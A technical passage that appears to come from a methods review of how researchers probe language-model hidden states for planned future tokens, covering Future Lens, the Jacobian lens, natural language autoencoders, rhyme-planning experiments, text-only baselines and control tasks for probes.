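
*Future Lens* reports a peak above 48% for the learned prompt. A bigram baseline built from counts of token pairs in 900,000 documents reached 20.1%. At this layer, the fixed prompt did no better than the bigram baseline, and the linear maps beat the baseline by about five percentage points, so most of the apparent success of *Future Lens* comes from the learned prompt.

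Accuracy also depended heavily on how confident the model was in its next-token prediction. At k = 2, the learned prompt had these accuracies:

| Model's confidence | Accuracy of the learned prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

Pal and colleagues suggest that users can generally trust the decoded tokens when the model is confident. This advice is useful for forecasting a model's output but less useful for testing a restriction, because a model is often confident when the visible text nearly determines what comes next. In those cases, an observer without access to the hidden states would also predict those tokens well.

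The researchers measured accuracy on named entities that span several tokens to see whether the decoder was only completing long names. The learned prompt scored 44% at k = 2, 42% at k = 3 and 37% at k = 4, similar to or slightly below its accuracy on the whole test set. They conclude that information about later tokens is widespread and not limited to names.

They also built an interactive tool that displays the four upcoming tokens each hidden state seems to encode. Given "Marty McFly from", the decoded tokens at "from" change from places such as Australia and Boston to "Back to the Future" in later layers.

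The learned prompt decoded later tokens best from the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. Pal and colleagues infer that the middle layers encode information about later tokens. The design of the decoder probably explains part of this pattern. A transplanted state can affect later positions only through attention in the layers above it, so a state transplanted near the top has little chance to affect them, and one transplanted after the last layer cannot affect them at all. Accuracy at k = 2 would therefore drop there even if the last layer fully encoded the token.

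### What the 48% figure includes

To simplify the analysis, Pal and colleagues drew all their training and test positions from places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. This favors predictable text, such as the endings of words and common phrases. The learned prompt's average accuracy depends on the mix of confidence levels in the test set. It would be 75% if the four confidence groups made up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the test set, but 44% if they made up 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. An accuracy measured on selected positions therefore does not carry over to ordinary text. The same selection rule would also give a restricted and an unrestricted model different test items, because the two models make different mistakes.

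When the researchers use the transplant methods to predict a token at k = 2 or beyond, they also give the model the correct tokens in between, which affects what the score measures. To predict "City", for example, the decoder receives the hidden state from "in" followed by the words "New York". A language model given "New York" will assign "City" a high probability whatever the transplanted state contains.

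The linear maps do not receive the tokens generated after the hidden state, so the difference between 25% and 49% reflects those extra tokens as well as the stronger decoder. At k = 2 and in late layers, the extra token may add little, because the hidden state there already contains the model's choice of next token. The extra tokens help more as k increases. At k = 4, the decoder receives three tokens generated after the hidden state being probed, so its task is close to ordinary next-token prediction. This may be why accuracy on named entities fell only from 44% to 37%, while Ma and Rui's linear probes had no advantage left by k = 8.

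When using a learned soft prompt, one can measure how much the intermediate tokens contribute by giving the decoder the same tokens with a hidden state from an unrelated text. Only the accuracy above this baseline comes from the original hidden state. Transplanting the hidden state after the last layer would also provide a baseline, since the later predictions would then depend only on the soft prompt and the intermediate tokens.

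### How strong a probe should be

Take a variant of Shai and colleagues' three-bit process in which the third bit comes several tokens after the two random ones, a and b. It is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match. Someone wants to know whether the hidden state at b already contains the third bit. If it contains only a and b as two separate numbers, a linear probe computes

score = w₁a + w₂b + c

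No choice of weights helps on average. Raising w₁ improves the answer when b is 0 and makes it worse by the same amount when b is 1. Training with cross-entropy therefore brings both weights to zero, and the probe gives each answer a 50% probability. A non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, can also multiply its inputs, so it can compute a + b − 2ab, which equals the third bit.

| What the hidden state contains | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
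|---|---|---|
| Neither bit | 50% | 50% |
| a and b only | 50% | 100% |
| a, b and the third bit | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, the non-linear probe predicts a later token perfectly even though the model has not computed it, because the probe works out the answer from information about the past.

The choice of probe depends on what the restriction was meant to do. A linear probe is more useful for testing whether the model prepared the later token, because it separates the last two rows. To test whether the restriction removed the information altogether, a non-linear probe is more useful because it separates the first two rows. A linear probe could fail on a restricted model only because the model stores the information in another form.

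It makes sense to run both linear and non-linear probes, with the same probe size, training data and training time for the restricted and unrestricted models. If the restriction lowers the linear score but not the non-linear one, the hidden states probably still contain the information needed to predict later tokens, but the model no longer combines it in advance. Linear probes can also mislead, because a matrix with 206 million weights can memorize a good deal from 100,000 examples, and a wide hidden state may contain a useful combination such as ab by accident. Control tasks and text-only baselines can expose these problems.

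A learned prompt is far stronger than a small neural network because it uses all of the language model's layers above the transplanted state. If a middle-layer state records only that the text is about the location of Madison Square Garden, the later layers can still retrieve "New York". *Future Lens* reports a hint of this. The learned prompt's advantage was especially large when the text ended in a longer token, and the paper suggests that the information about how to continue was not directly accessible to a linear map but became accessible through the model's own parameters. Since those parameters belong to the model under study, success still shows what the model could do with the state, but not that the model had done it by that layer.

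Using a second model as the decoder creates another problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods in which one language model describes another's hidden states in words. The descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew, and that model could reconstruct the original prompt from the hidden states. A decoder that can reconstruct the prompt can also continue it, so it would appear to find future tokens in any model whose hidden states preserve the text, even a perfectly myopic one. A bigram baseline is far too weak for such a decoder, and a fair comparison needs a text predictor about as capable as the decoder.

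### The Jacobian lens

The decoders in *Future Lens* all need a target at a chosen distance, except the fixed prompt, which needs no training. In 2026, researchers introduced two decoders that don't require choosing in advance which token to look for.

The first is the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, it records how much each number in a last-layer hidden state changes when each number in an earlier hidden state changes slightly. The researchers compute it for many pairs of positions and take the average:

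J = average of ∂(last-layer state at position t′) / ∂(state h at position t), for t′ ≥ t

The average covers all starting positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training text. Each layer has its own matrix J, and the lens applies it before the usual final step:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The average is meant to separate what a hidden state generally tends to make the model write from its effect in one particular context.

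According to *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, fitting the lens means running unlabeled prompts through a frozen model and backpropagating, and the result works for any later task but only for that checkpoint. A restricted and an unrestricted model therefore need separate lenses. Direct calculation takes one backward pass for every number in the last-layer state, which would be 4,096 passes per prompt for a model like GPT-J.

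An average derivative may seem an odd thing to use as a decoder. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects it to the best linear readout, partly through a result related to Stein's lemma. For a single number h with a normal distribution, the lemma states that

average of f′(h) = Cov(h, f(h)) / Var(h)

The right-hand side is the slope of the straight line that best fits f. For normally distributed h with variance 1 and f(h) = h³, both sides equal 3. When the distribution is not normal, the two sides can differ. If h is always either −1 or 1, then h³ equals h, so the best line has a slope of 1, but the average derivative is still 3. The Jacobian lens thus approximates a linear probe under favorable conditions. The paper works out how the lens deviates from the probe when the hidden states are not normally distributed or the model is strongly non-linear.

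A trained probe can use anything in the hidden state that correlates with the target, while the Jacobian measures the effect of changing that state. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which relies on correlation, tended to "skip ahead" to the model's output while the model was still computing an intermediate step that did not appear in that output.

The Jacobian lens ranks tokens highly if the hidden state makes them more likely, on average, at the current position or a later one. The ranking does not show the distance k because it averages over all these positions. Gurnee and colleagues found that their qualitative results held when they counted only effects on the current position. This is reassuring for the lens as a general tool, but it means that a concept's presence in the ranking is not, by itself, evidence that the model prepared it for later.

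Myopic training code detaches earlier hidden states, so an engineer who uses it to compute the Jacobian has to turn the detaching off before fitting the lens. Otherwise, every derivative from a later position to an earlier state will be zero, and earlier states will wrongly appear to have no effect on later outputs.

The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to showing the next token. *U-Space* reads its hidden states two-thirds of the way through each model. The lens also has one direction per token, so it has no single direction for a planned word that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to extend the method to concepts that span several tokens.

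Gurnee and colleagues also use the lens to change what a model writes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the first line of a couplet:

"The soldier marched into the night,"

At the start of the second line, the lens ranked "fight" highly, and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers then measured how much of the "fight" direction and the "light" direction each hidden state contained and exchanged the two amounts. If V is the matrix whose columns are the two directions and c contains the two amounts, the new state is

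h + V(swapped c − c)

The swap leaves everything in the hidden state outside those two directions unchanged. Afterward, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters because that word comes before the rhyme. In this couplet, a representation of the later word affected both that word and the word before it, as planning requires.

This is a single example, however, and the swap covered every token position, including those in the second line, so it does not show that the model had selected the rhyme by the line break, or how long it represented the word before writing it. Gurnee and colleagues report that similar swaps worked in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5, but those trials used 50 factual prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant"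 changed the answer from 8 to 6. These results are good evidence that the model uses what the lens reads, but the intermediate step in such a prompt is not a word the model will write later.

### Natural language autoencoders

The most elaborate reader produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original hidden state. Training minimizes

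‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction. Training doesn't require anyone to provide the correct description or choose a later token as the target.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being read. Training from plain copies was unstable, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text that had produced each hidden state. This raised the share of variance that the reconstruction explains to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

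These figures are weak evidence of whether a description includes a planned word. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of a hidden state their lens can express in a few tokens never accounted for more than 10% of the state's variance, yet it had a large effect on what the model reported. If the same is true here, a reconstruction could explain 80% of the variance and still miss the planned word.

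The researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the newline before the second line, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Anthropic's short announcement of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, states that the explanations show the model planning this ending. The full paper says only that they "suggest" such a plan, and then tests it.

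For the test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the resulting states, and added it to the model's hidden state at the newline. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were incoherent.

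This links the hidden state at the newline to the last word of the next line more directly than the "fight" example does, because the researchers changed only that one position. But it is weaker evidence that the model plans the words leading up to the rhyme. One edited line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". "Ferocious" would suit a rabbit just as well, and the line doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that adding a direction built from text about a mouse might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely in general.

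The researchers also warn that the descriptions can be false. At the newline, the verbalizer's description included an earlier line of verse that did not exist. For text about Korean historical records, the description included a specific source that was not in the text. False claims about the input were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any important finding by another method.

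The researchers advise readers to distrust specific details, such as a prediction that the next line will end in "rabbit". They could measure the error rate only for claims about the visible text, because there is nothing to check claims about the model's internal processing against. The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* makes the same point about the initial training, calling the starting descriptions "plausible" instead of "true" because nobody knows the underlying computation.

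The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could also have guessed "rabbit" from a hidden state that encodes a carrot, a comic couplet and the sound of "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less prone to such inferences because it receives only one hidden state, not the whole text. That may reduce the problem, but the experiments on reconstructing prompts show that a single state can hold a lot of the text.

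The method also requires the model to write explanations, which a model as small as Wu and colleagues' myopic GPT-2 cannot do. A larger model could serve as the verbalizer, but it would be far better at predicting how texts continue than the model it was describing. For models this small, linear and small non-linear probes take less compute, and their errors are much easier to measure.

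## Choosing what to decode and what to compare it with

A probe's accuracy means little without a defined target and a baseline to beat. Researchers have mostly tried to decode three kinds of target: the exact token k steps ahead in ordinary text, a word that earlier text constrains from a distance (such as a rhyme), or a property of a whole answer (such as its length). A lookahead restriction should affect these targets very differently.

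### Which targets a restriction should affect

Ordinary text provides the most data, because every position is a training example. But a restriction should change probe scores the least on ordinary text, because most of what a simple probe finds there seems to help predict the next token too. An unchanged score at k = 2 after myopic training is therefore only weak evidence that the restriction failed.

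A rhyme is a more sensitive target. In an example from Ma and Rui, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the model continues with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." At the newline, the model only has to predict "and", and knowing that the line will end in "night" barely helps. Most of the reward for choosing "night" so early would come from later positions, and myopic training removes that part. A small reward remains because human poets choose the words of a line to suit its ending, so a model trained on their verse can predict the start of a line slightly better if it guesses the rhyme.

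The restriction should make the choice among rhymes, such as "night" over "light" or "sight", harder to decode at the newline. It should have less effect on the sound of the rhyme, because the word "fright" remains in the text and the model can attend to it at the end of the second line.

Properties of the whole answer are a poor test of a restriction on next-token training, because they also help a model predict the next token. An essay begins differently from a one-word reply, so a rough idea of the length helps a model predict the first token. When a model explains its answer before giving it, knowing the answer helps in the same way, since the answer determines how the explanation should start.

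| Target | Why a myopic model might still encode it | Expected effect of a working restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Token k steps ahead in ordinary text | Topic, grammar and the next token all give clues | Small |
| Rhyme family, at the newline | The first rhyme word is in the text | Small |
| Particular rhyme word, at the newline | The topic of the first line gives clues | Largest |
| Length or final answer | It helps with the first token, and the prompt largely settles it | Small |

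### Decoding the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui tested whether a probe can decode the upcoming rhyme from the hidden state at the newline after a couplet's first line. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 rhyming couplets, asking for varied subjects and rhyme schemes. They deleted the second lines and had each model under study write its own, always taking the most probable token. The probe's target was the last word of the model's own line.

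They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and position on 1,000 couplets and tested it on the other 200. The positions were the last word of the first line, the newline and the tokens that followed. They measured exact accuracy, mainly by checking whether the correct word was among the probe's five highest-scoring tokens, and rhyme accuracy, which counted any word with the right sound as correct. They took the sounds from the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a list of English words with their pronunciations.

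The rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average. At that distance in ordinary text, the same kind of probe was no better than token frequencies. At the newline of a couplet, the probe did far better in the three largest models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. Probes on the last word of the first line also did well, doing best in early layers.

Accuracy then dropped sharply at the first token of the second line, even though it is one step closer to the rhyme. In ordinary text, accuracy rises as the target gets closer, so distance alone can't explain the drop. Something about the end of the first line makes the rhyme unusually easy to decode there.

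To compare models of different sizes, Ma and Rui subtracted the accuracy at the position after the newline from the accuracy at the newline, and recorded the largest difference at any layer. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the confidence intervals included zero for every model up to 8 billion parameters, but the largest model in each family had a clear advantage. Ma and Rui interpret this as an ability that emerges with scale.

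The 0.38 is too large to be noise, but the 0.11 is less certain. With 200 test couplets and an accuracy near 50%, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors at the 25 layers were independent, the largest difference would average about 0.10 even if the true difference were zero at every layer. Errors at neighboring layers are closely correlated, so the real bias is smaller, but the published intervals don't account for picking the best layer. Choosing the layer on one set of couplets and measuring the advantage on another would remove this bias.

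Part of the growth with scale may also arise because small models often fail to rhyme at all. Hanna and Ameisen gave the smallest Qwen-3 model the line "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," and it replied "And where the stars are born, they sing," which left no rhyme for a probe to find. If such lines stay in the data, they will weaken the signal at the newline in small models. It would help to report the results separately for lines that rhyme and lines that don't.

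The ordinary-text experiment is also a limited control. Its probe has to predict every kind of token, while the couplet probe only predicts words that end lines of verse, which are far fewer and more repetitive. A closer control would be to have the models write two unrhymed lines of the same length and decode the last word of the second.

Finally, the newline's advantage over the next position is a comparison between two hidden states. Neither number measures how well someone could guess the rhyme from the first line.

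### Decoding properties of a whole answer

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to decode properties of an answer from the hidden states of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They studied four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Property | What the model had to do | Score from guessing |
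|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Follow an instruction | Zero correlation |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a math problem | Zero correlation |
| Animal character | Continue a story | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | 20% |
| Whether the answer is correct | Answer a hard question | 50% |
| Whether its stance fits the facts | Discuss a claim, then agree or disagree | 50% |

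The probes beat guessing on all six. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models and less strongly in the base models. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, for example when they were trained on one collection of math problems and tested on a harder one. Within each model family, larger models gave better results. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan at least part of their response as soon as they read the prompt. Similarly, *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions about length, treats a high correlation between the hidden state at the first generated token and the final length as a sign that the model has already set the length of its answer.

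Random guessing is a very weak baseline for these tasks. One multiple-choice question is where Sammy might go if he "wanted to go to where the people were", and the options include a desert, a race track and populated areas. Anyone who reads the question can predict the model's answer. A reader can also tell that a request for an essay will get a longer reply than a request for a date. The transfer between datasets doesn't show that the probes detect more than a reader could infer from the prompt, because a rule such as "complicated problems take more steps" transfers too.

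Dong and colleagues point out that several properties become decodable only in the middle or late layers, and argue that this indicates learned computation rather than simple statistical correlation. But understanding a prompt also takes many layers, so a model that had interpreted the prompt but computed nothing about its reply could show the same pattern.

They also prompted the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better, so the probes were far more accurate. This shows that the models' hidden states contain information missing from their estimates, but the comparison can't serve as a text-only baseline because the probes were trained on many examples of real lengths, while the models received at most a few. A fair baseline would be a separate text classifier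 trained on the same prompts and lengths.

In the story task, Hanna and Ameisen found that a probe could decode the animal but that the model mostly didn't rely on that information. Their appendix makes this result more convincing. Copying in the hidden states from another prompt guaranteed that the continuation would begin with that prompt's first word, so the intervention took effect, but the animal changed in fewer than 30% of cases. The effect was somewhat larger in Llama-3 8B, the only model also studied by Dong and colleagues, who leave the causal question to future work.

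### Common words and predictable text

A confound is something other than the effect of interest that could produce the same result. The most basic one for a probe is word frequency, since a probe that ignores the hidden state can still learn which tokens are common and always predict those. A unigram baseline, which guesses from frequencies alone, shows how accurate such a probe would be. For ordinary text, Ma and Rui rightly built theirs from the models' own continuations, because word frequencies in model output differ from those in human writing. For couplets, the frequencies should come only from the last words of the second lines, and a probe that gets five guesses should be compared with a baseline that also gets five.

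A unigram baseline doesn't account for how predictable text is from its context. In the two-token chain that repeats with probability 0.9, a probe at k = 4 would score 70% even though the model had not prepared for future tokens, while a unigram baseline would score 50%. A bigram baseline like the one in *Future Lens* avoids this problem at short distances by using the last visible token. For larger k, the counts should come from pairs of tokens that are k steps apart.

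Whatever the baseline, the quantity to report is

gain over baseline = A_probe − A_text

Both accuracies should come from the same items and the same scoring rule.

The best possible text-only prediction is easy to calculate for a two-token chain, but it is not a useful baseline for a real language model because no probe could beat it. A hidden state depends only on the visible text and the model's weights, so someone with enough computing power could reproduce it from the text and predict at least as well as any probe. If the model always writes its most probable token, they could run a copy of the model until it reached the target and score 100%.

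A useful baseline therefore has to be limited, and its limits determine what it means for the probe to beat it. A sensible rule is that the baseline must predict the later token directly, without generating the tokens in between, and train on at least as many examples as the probe. If the probe still does better, the model has already computed something useful for predicting that token that the baseline couldn't easily compute itself. A weak baseline makes any hidden state look impressive, so it is best to report several baselines.

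| Baseline | What it uses | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | How often each target occurs | Common words |
| Bigram at distance k | The last visible token | Local patterns in the text |
| First rhyme word | The word at the end of the first line | Copying of that word |
| Small text model | All the visible text | Topic and style |

### Probes that memorize their labels

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. If the hidden state identifies the current word, the probe can memorize a label for each word, and its accuracy then shows little about what else the hidden state contains. This risk is considerable for future tokens. A full linear probe on Gemma-3-27B has about 1.4 billion weights (5,376 for each of 262,208 tokens), and Ma and Rui had 1,000 couplets to train it on.

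Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They were decoding parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a verb. Since the labels are random, the model can't have learned them, and a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorizing its label. They then defined

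selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the large network can memorize random labels nearly as well as it learns real ones. Restricting the probe's rank, which forces it to compress the hidden state into a few numbers before making a prediction, reduced this memorization and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer examples and penalizing large weights also helped. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

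Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer does well because it makes the word's identity easier to read, not because it represents parts of speech better. The same could happen when comparing the newline with the next position, since the newline comes directly after the rhyme word.

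Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check on a probe's capacity, but other researchers have found weaknesses in it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a plain lookup table with no learned parameters solves a control task almost perfectly. It returns the label it saw in training, or the most common label if the word is new, so its accuracy is

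1 − (share of new words) × (error rate of guessing the most common label)

If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label is right for 20% of them, the table scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 96%. The control task is so easy because each word has exactly one label, whereas real language is ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the hidden states and the probe.

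Both problems matter for couplets, and the first has a simple fix. "Fright" can lead to "night" in one couplet and "light" in another, so a control task with one fixed label per word would be easier than the real task. A better control swaps whole sets of endings between words. Every couplet whose first line ends in "fright" gets an ending that followed "stone", and every "stone" couplet gets one that followed some other word. This keeps the ambiguity and the overall frequencies but removes the rhyme. A probe can solve this control only for test couplets whose first rhyme word also appears in training, so the share of such couplets should be reported with the result.

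The second problem can even be useful for studying copying. If a probe does well on this control at the newline, the hidden state there must identify the first rhyme word clearly enough for the probe to map it to its label.

### A baseline from the first rhyme word

Attention at the newline can copy information from the word just before it. If that word is "fright", a probe on the newline's hidden state could learn that "fright" tends to lead to "night", even if the model hadn't chosen a rhyme. Ma and Rui list this first among the alternative explanations for their probing results, and their later interventions suggest that most of their models don't use the information at the newline.

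In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B pairs of poems that were identical up to the newline before the fourth line, except for the last word of the third. The hidden states at that newline differed, so they recorded something about the word. But when he replaced the state at every layer with the one from the other poem, the fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement. Gemma 2 2B is a small model, but the result shows that the hidden state at a newline can record information about the rhyme word without detectably influencing the rhyme.

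Copying makes rhyme accuracy especially hard to interpret. If the model rhymes 80% of the time, a predictor that always repeats the last word of the first line, such as "fright", will have the right sound equally often, unless the scoring excludes repeated words. A probe that had found only that word could do as well, so we would expect high rhyme accuracy at the newline from copying alone.

For exact accuracy, the baseline has to estimate which rhyme the model prefers after each first word. It needs only the first rhyme word r₁ and the last word r₂ that the model wrote in each training couplet:

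P(r₂ | r₁) = [n(r₁, r₂) + m × P(r₂ | rhyme family of r₁)] / [n(r₁) + m]

Here n(r₁) is the number of training couplets whose first line ends in r₁, and n(r₁, r₂) is the number of those couplets in which the model then wrote r₂. The constant m controls how much the estimate relies on the whole rhyme family when r₁ is rare.

Suppose "fright" is the first rhyme word in four training couplets, and the second is "night" in three of them and "light" in one. Across the whole family of first words ending in the same sound, the second word is "night" 40% of the time and "light" 30%. With m = 4, the estimate for "night" is (3 + 4 × 0.4) / 8, or 57.5%, and for "light" it is (1 + 4 × 0.3) / 8, or 27.5%, so the baseline predicts "night". For a first word that isn't in the training couplets, such as "kite", the baseline uses the family's 40% and 30%, and for an unknown family it can use the overall frequencies.

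The baseline doesn't need hidden states, so it can train on many more couplets than the probe. It helps to report one version trained on the same couplets as the probe, for a fair comparison, and one trained on as much data as possible, to better estimate how much can be predicted from the first word alone. Another option is to train the same linear probe on the model's input vector for the first rhyme word, before any layer has processed it. That vector depends only on the token, so the probe has the same capacity but no access to the rest of the line.

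The difference between the two accuracies is often small compared with its error. If the probe alone is right on b items and the baseline alone is right on c items out of n, then

gain = (b − c) / n

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With 200 test couplets, b = 30 and c = 20, the gain is 5 percentage points and the margin is about 7, so the result is compatible with no gain. The same proportions in 2,000 couplets would give a margin of about 2 points. This calculation requires a record of which items each predictor got right. Ma and Rui didn't store one, so they had to use an approximation for the difference between positions.

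A probe can beat the first-rhyme-word baseline even if the model hasn't chosen a word early, because the hidden state at the newline also contains information about the rest of the first line. If that line is about a soldier, for example, "fight" is a more likely rhyme than "kite". The baselines should therefore include the small text model. One can also collect many couplets with the same first rhyme word and train a probe to predict which rhyme the model will write. Since the first rhyme word is always the same, copying it can't help the probe. Any remaining success comes from the rest of the first line or from what the model computed from it, and the text model's accuracy shows how much of that could be guessed from the text alone.

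### Machine-written couplets and missing pronunciations

Using a language model to write the couplets is cheap. Hanna and Ameisen did so partly to avoid famous couplets that a model might have memorized, since a probe could then decode the ending from the model's memory of the poem. But machine-written verse has its own patterns, and Ma and Rui acknowledge that hidden regularities in their dataset could raise the probes' accuracy in ways that are hard to detect.

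Matthews and Hamilton measured how strong these habits are in *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026). They generated about 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, including several from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Each model produced roughly 10,000 to 20,000 distinct pairs of rhyming words within two lines of each other, but the most common 1% of those pairs, around 100 to 200, made up 30.7% to 49.8% of the occurrences.

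In a collection of 1,442 human poems, the top 1% of pairs made up only 11.87%. The comparison is rough, since the human collection is far smaller, has a different mix of forms and consists of published work. Couplets also shared fewer words with one another than any other form in the study. Still, the second lines in a probing experiment come from the same kinds of models, so a probe or baseline that has learned the pairs those models use most will often predict correctly.

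The first-rhyme-word baseline captures much of this if its counts come from the same model's completions. A stricter test excludes from the test set any rhyme pair that appears in the training couplets. If "fright" is paired only with "light" in training, the probe can't predict "night" from a memorized pair. Using new first lines written by people would reduce the influence of the machine's style without the risk that the model has memorized the poems, although the model under study would still produce the endings it tends to use most.

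A valid rhyme can also count as a failure because the pronouncing dictionary doesn't contain every word. Ma and Rui note that this may affect some rhyme families more than others. Measured accuracy also depends on the definition of a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time when both the vowel and the final consonant had to match, and about 80% when a matching vowel was enough, as in "craze" and "page". Changing the definition could shift a probe's rhyme accuracy by a similar amount.

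Researchers can limit these problems by settling the definition before they see the results, reporting how many words the dictionary lacks, and excluding the affected couplets when scoring both the probe and the baseline. Exact accuracy needs no dictionary, but it counts "light" as completely wrong when the model wrote "night", so it undervalues a probe that predicts the right sound but the wrong word.

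## Testing whether the model uses the decoded word

A model may not use what a probe decodes from its hidden state, even if the probe beats every text-only baseline. To test this, researchers change the hidden state, commonly in one of three ways, and check whether the model's output changes.

| Method | What the researcher changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Feature intervention | The strength of one or a few learned features | A second network that splits the model's activations into features |
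| Activation patching | A whole hidden state, replaced with one from another run | A matched pair of prompts |
| Steering | A hidden state, shifted in a chosen direction | Dozens of example prompts for each outcome |

### Suppressing and injecting a feature

Most later studies of rhyme respond to an experiment by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line about a carrot that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used, and it also wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected improvisation, in which the rhyme affects only the choice of the last word.

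These features come from a transcoder, a network that researchers train to imitate the model's MLPs using parts that are easier to interpret. In the simplest version, it converts an MLP's input h into a long list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the MLP's output from the list:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a simple non-linear function, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the hidden state. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. To intervene, they choose new activations z′ and add the difference to the MLP's output:

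change = W_dec (z′ − z)

Suppose the "rabbit" feature has an activation of 4 at the newline and the "green" feature has an activation of 0. Setting "rabbit" to −4 suppresses it by subtracting eight times its direction, and setting "green" to 6 injects it by adding six times its direction.

Lindsey and colleagues used a larger version, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can write to several later layers. They worked backward from the word "rabbit" to find which features had contributed to it. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated the candidates "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, and these raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

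To test this account, they suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature they had found in another poem, at one token position at a time. The probability of the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. This test is more specific about position than the swap of "fight" and "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which covered every position.

The "rabbit" feature also contributed to the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing the feature produced a different transition that suited "habit". In this couplet, one representation influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it, so it meets both conditions for planning.

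The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, injecting "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Few of these endings rhyme, so the 70% measures how strongly the injected feature controls the last word, not how often the model plans without intervention. The model also did not always adapt the earlier words to fit the injected one. One line about a bot became "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words do not lead up to "green".

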